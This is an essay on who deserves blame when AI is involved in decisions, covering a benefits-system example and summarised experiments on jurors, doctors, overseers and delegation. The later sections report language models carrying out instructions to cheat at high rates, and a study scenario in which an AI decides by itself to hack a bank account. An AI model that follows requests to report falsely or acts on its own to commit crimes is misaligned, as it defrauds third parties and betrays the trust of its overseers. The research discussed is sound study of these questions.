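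Suppose Helen reads the letter and sees the error, but her manager has forbidden all overrides. Colin keeps his benefit only if the manager allows overrides and Helen then uses one, just as the prisoner needs both the board and the governor. On the formal definition, the ban creates a gap, because Helen can't save the benefit and the manager couldn't be sure she would have used an override. In ordinary terms, the manager is clearly to blame, since a ban with no way to refer exceptions was bound to let known errors through. Helen isn't to blame for the decision, but she must answer for what she did once she knew of the error. If a note from her would have let Colin win his appeal after one month, her silence cost him £1,500, and she can deserve blame for that unless speaking up would have put her job at serious risk.

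Finally, suppose that Helen runs the office and chose the system herself, and no caseworker looks at its decisions. She has never heard of Colin. If the office makes 10,000 decisions a year, she has cut its errors from 500 to 200, and she could foresee that about 200 would remain. Her choice was justified if she had the system tested on medical letters, arranged quick appeals and set sensible limits. She could, for instance, have protected Colin by letting the system award benefits by itself but not stop them. If she skipped the tests to save money, she was negligent. If she chose the system because it would stop more benefits, and then told claimants like Colin that the computer had decided, she was presenting her own decision as the computer's.

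If Helen did all she reasonably could, perhaps nobody is to blame for Colin's loss. She must still answer for it, because she put the system into use and had a duty to guard against errors like this one. She should explain what happened, repay the £2,000 with any charges on his rent, and look for other claimants whose letters say "discharged". The company that trained the system has questions to answer too, but Helen should ask them so that Colin doesn't have to find out which engineer to contact.

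## How people judge and behave when AI is involved: the experiments

Helen may deserve no blame for the decision that stopped Colin's benefit, but Colin or a jury could still blame her. Researchers have run many experiments on whom people blame when AI is involved, and on how people behave when they can leave a decision to AI. These experiments can't settle who deserves blame, because even if three-quarters of a sample blame Helen, they may all be wrong.

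The results are still relevant to the moral question. Jurors, voters and managers penalize people, so it matters what influences them. Experiments can also reveal inconsistent judgments. If people blame Helen less merely because the same software was described differently, at least one of their judgments must be mistaken, even if we can't tell which.

### Punishing people who took selfish advice

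Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested how much advice excuses a selfish act. They asked 60 people either to keep £4 or to keep £2.40 and give £1.60 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice, written by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4, that recommended one of the options. Then 633 Americans learned about choices like these and could spend up to 80p of their own money per choice to punish the person who made it. Each penny they spent took three pence from that person.

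On average, these evaluators chose to take 65p from people who had been selfish without any advice, 52p from people who had followed selfish advice, and 73p from people who had ignored advice to share. Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or from AI (evaluators spent 4.35 points out of a possible 20 for human advice and 4.33 for AI advice). Each evaluator judged every combination, so anyone who thought AI advice was a worse excuse could have punished the people who followed it more heavily.

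The evaluators held human advisers only slightly more responsible than AI ones. On a scale from 0 (the person who chose is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), selfish choices that followed advice scored 38 when the adviser was human and 36 when it was AI. Leib and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and suggest that the gap may have been too small for anyone to pay for. They also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms, though in this experiment that preference would have shifted little responsibility.

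People who followed selfish advice probably did not deserve lighter punishment. They knew exactly what each option would do and were free to choose either, so they had the control and knowledge that blame normally requires. The evaluators also punished generous people slightly more if they had ignored selfish advice than if they had received none (2.2 points against 1.9). This is hard to defend, and suggests that some evaluators disliked seeing people ignore advice.

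### Dividing blame among user, AI and developer

In Leib's experiment the AI system only gave advice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that acts. In all five of their studies, someone's bank account is hacked and money disappears. One study had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss and how much it was to blame, using a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each party. The average blame ratings varied greatly with who had decided what:

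| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking and AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money and AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking and a human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money and a human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When only one party thought of the crime, participants mostly blamed that party. When both knew what they were doing, participants mostly blamed the human, whether that person had given the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI system that obeys an order as having little choice. That seems sensible, but the user's score of 49 in the third story is harder to justify, because there the AI system chose both the goal and the crime.

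When a developer was added to the story, participants judged the user less harshly, especially if the user had asked only for money, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. In one version the developer ignored tests showing that the system could attack banks, and in another it never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer similarly in both.

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado now described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The two figures come from separate groups, so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop. If the effect is real, the participants made a mistake, because a person's blame should depend on what she did and knew, not on how many parts the system is described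 as having. A company could exploit this by describing its product as a long chain of tools.

Observers hold a human reviewer less responsible for a bad decision when he had less power to prevent it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three accounts of a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. The reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.6 out of 7 when AI had only searched documents, 4.4 when it had recommended a decision that he could check and change, and 3.9 when he had mainly looked for procedural errors. The AI system's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8 across the same accounts. Because the accounts changed both the software's abilities and the reviewer's powers, we can't tell which change mattered. Liu and Li's records also don't show why they dropped 18 of 318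 candidates. The pattern is still reasonable, since a reviewer with less power to find an error usually deserves less blame for missing it.

### Where blame goes when the AI system can't pay

A court can't order software to compensate anyone. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, examined how people reassign the blame they would otherwise place on an AI system. Each of the 199 American participants acted as a juror in two of four cases. In one case, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her videos and used it to fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Then they learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided it again among the other three.

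In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In the second round, this participant moved the AI system's 15% to the deployer, raising the deployer's share to 55%, as it should be if the deployer should answer for its own software. Another participant started with the same numbers but ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the second participant's changes would reduce compensation for a $100,000 loss by $15,000.

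How common this was depends on the measure. If we assume the deployer should inherit the AI system's whole share of the fault, then 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system (73%) wrongly moved some of that share to the victim or the user. But a juror may have scaled up the other three shares until they added to 100 again, which would raise the victim's share without any new hostility to the victim. If we allow for this, the figure is 26 out of 95 (27%). Those 26 are only about 7% of all the judgments that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, because most judgments had given the AI system no fault.

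Even that may be too high, because some people change their numbers when asked again, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list. The 73% figure still matters to victims, who lose the money whatever the juror's reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a deployer and a user have both been careless, the victim should be able to collect the full compensation from either. This would help a victim when the user has no money, but not when jurors shift the blame to the victim, as they did in the second juror's case.

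### Jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

Ruth's radiologist had to decide whether to trust her own reading of a scan or the AI system's warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the medical journal *NEJM AI*, on how jurors would judge such a doctor. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists who had each missed something serious, and decided whether they were liable. For a missed brain bleed, 56% found the radiologist liable when the story didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI system had found it.

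The harsher verdicts are partly reasonable, because a warning gives a doctor a reason to look again, so ignoring one can be worse than missing the same bleed unaided. But the jurors knew the warning was correct, and the radiologist did not. A flag on a routine scan can easily be a false alarm, as the mammogram figures showed. Bernstein thinks people often imagine that AI gets everything right. In the version where the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the system wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Both stories concerned a missed finding, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a healthy patient.

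The order in which the doctor works also affects the verdict. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up in *Nature Health*, again about a brain bleed that AI had found and a radiologist had missed. In one version, she read the scan only after the AI system had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of the 282 mock jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care after one reading, but only 53% after two. This gives some support for having doctors record their own reading first, though it shows only that the practice protects the doctor.

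Jurors also judge doctors who choose a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice on treatment, after which the patient comes to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. The doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have chosen the same dose of chemotherapy. The averages are easiest to understand when we arrange them by the dose the patient actually received:

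| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | US laypeople | German laypeople | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' third average as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

The Americans rated the doctor about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI system supported the dose given, whether or not it was the standard one, and about 0.3 points more reasonable when the dose was standard, whatever the AI system advised. German doctors judged a colleague who gave an unusual dose much more harshly when it went against the AI system's advice than when the system supported it. German laypeople judged these two cases almost the same. Every average rating was above the midpoint, so no group thought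 the doctor clearly unreasonable.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This seems right, but the same figures could lead doctors to agree with the AI to protect themselves. The data are from 2023 and 2024, when people had less experience with AI, and the researchers excluded nearly half the American participants, mostly for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

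### How responsible overseers feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible they themselves felt. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times, for example in bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to pick an action or reject all the options. A simulated AI system greyed out any of the six actions it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they picked.

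Participants who could pick only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood it less. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. It's unclear whether having a single option changed how people judged the AI system. The abstract reports no change, but the results include a statistically significant difference.

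Faas and colleagues take this as evidence that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But in the last round every action led to a crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice. Participants with six buttons could no more prevent the crash than those with one, yet they felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice. An employer could exploit this by giving a caseworker several useless options, so that she feels guilty about errors she could not have prevented and is more willing to serve as a moral crumple zone.

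The restrictions also improved decisions only when they left a single option, and people with two options did no better than people with six. In this task, at least, a designer could not get both better results and overseers who felt responsible.

### When reliance lightens blame

Relying on AI seems to reduce a person's blame mostly by leaving them less choice. The legal reviewer who could do little except check procedure was blamed less, and the overseers with one button felt less responsible. Taking advice reduced blame only modestly, whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. Someone who ordered an AI system to commit a crime scored 87 for blame, the same as someone who committed it on an AI system's orders.

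Using an AI system can also increase the blame people receive. Radiologists who missed something the system had found were judged more harshly than those who had worked alone. Leib's evaluators similarly punished selfish people more when they had ignored advice to share. A professional who cares mainly about avoiding blame therefore has a reason to follow the system when she is unsure, even if her own judgment would have served the patient better.

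The studies disagree most about whether people blame the AI system itself. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it at least 47 out of 100 whenever it did the hacking, but most of Nguyen and colleagues' participants gave it nothing in either case. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this. Carro and Lagnado asked about blame in general, and participants could blame the AI system more without blaming the user less. Nguyen and colleagues first taught people the legal meaning of fault, then asked them to divide exactly 100% of it. Earlier research on self-driving cars is also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that one team found less blame for the automated driver when both it and a human had erred, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested.

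Most of these results come from people who read a short story online and already knew it ended badly. Real jurors listen to witnesses, see the person they are judging and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. Leib's evaluators did pay to punish, which makes their answers more credible, but only pennies were at stake. The comparisons between versions of a story are more trustworthy than the percentages. The experiments give good reason to think a correct AI warning counts against a radiologist, but not that 75% of real jurors would find her liable.

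### Getting a machine to cheat

People who rely on AI may also behave differently because of it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people roll a die ten times in private and report the results. They earned as many cents as the numbers they reported, so an honest person could expect about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six would get 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. How many were honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

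- About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, such as what to report after rolling a two.
- About 50% were honest when they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, some of which contained false reports.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

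A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly each method makes people ask for a lie. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" can hardly miss that she is cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can pursue the money without telling the machine to lie. The dial may exaggerate the effect a little, since people tend to pick a middle setting when given a row of them. But the results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

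The person who turns the dial is still to blame for the false reports, because she could easily foresee them. She is like a benefits manager who tells a system to maximise savings and never asks how it does so. If the system starts rejecting valid claims, the manager can't excuse herself by saying she never told it to.

When people could write their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human agents and language models about equally often. In a later experiment, participants reported earnings that were subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%, a small but detectable difference.

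The agents differed far more. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The language models followed about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but somebody has to write a new ban for every task.

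A dishonest employer who replaces clerks with software may therefore lose people who would have refused to cheat. More cheating will then happen even if the employer asks for no more than before.

### Taking orders from a machine

The human agents in Köbis's study were refusing orders from other people. There is less evidence about orders from AI, and Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, observe that the effects of AI authority on behaviour remain poorly understood. Other researchers ran four experiments on unethical instructions at work, with 1,701 participants in all. Employees were consistently less willing to follow such instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, and the first experiment suggested that this was partly because of how much of a mind they thought each supervisor had.

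Other experiments concern requests and opinions, which people may treat differently. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), after participants thought they had finished, a robot rolled into the room carrying a tablet that invited them to answer up to 300 more questions. The researchers counted how many questions people agreed to answer. This is a good measure of compliance because the task is tedious and people are free to refuse. However, the experiment compared a short robot with a tall one, not a robot with a person.

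UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which a robot sometimes disagreed with the participants. About two-thirds of them changed their minds when it did, although the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong. The advice was random. People who would refuse a machine's order to do something wrong may still accept its opinion about the facts, so an employer can get much the same result as an obeyed order by having the machine give them a false opinion.

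None of these participants stood to lose a job. A case manager whose employer fires people for missing an algorithm's target is under much more pressure, most of it from the employer. Researchers would have to study real workplaces to find out how she would behave, and compare staff who may override a system freely with staff who are penalized for doing so.
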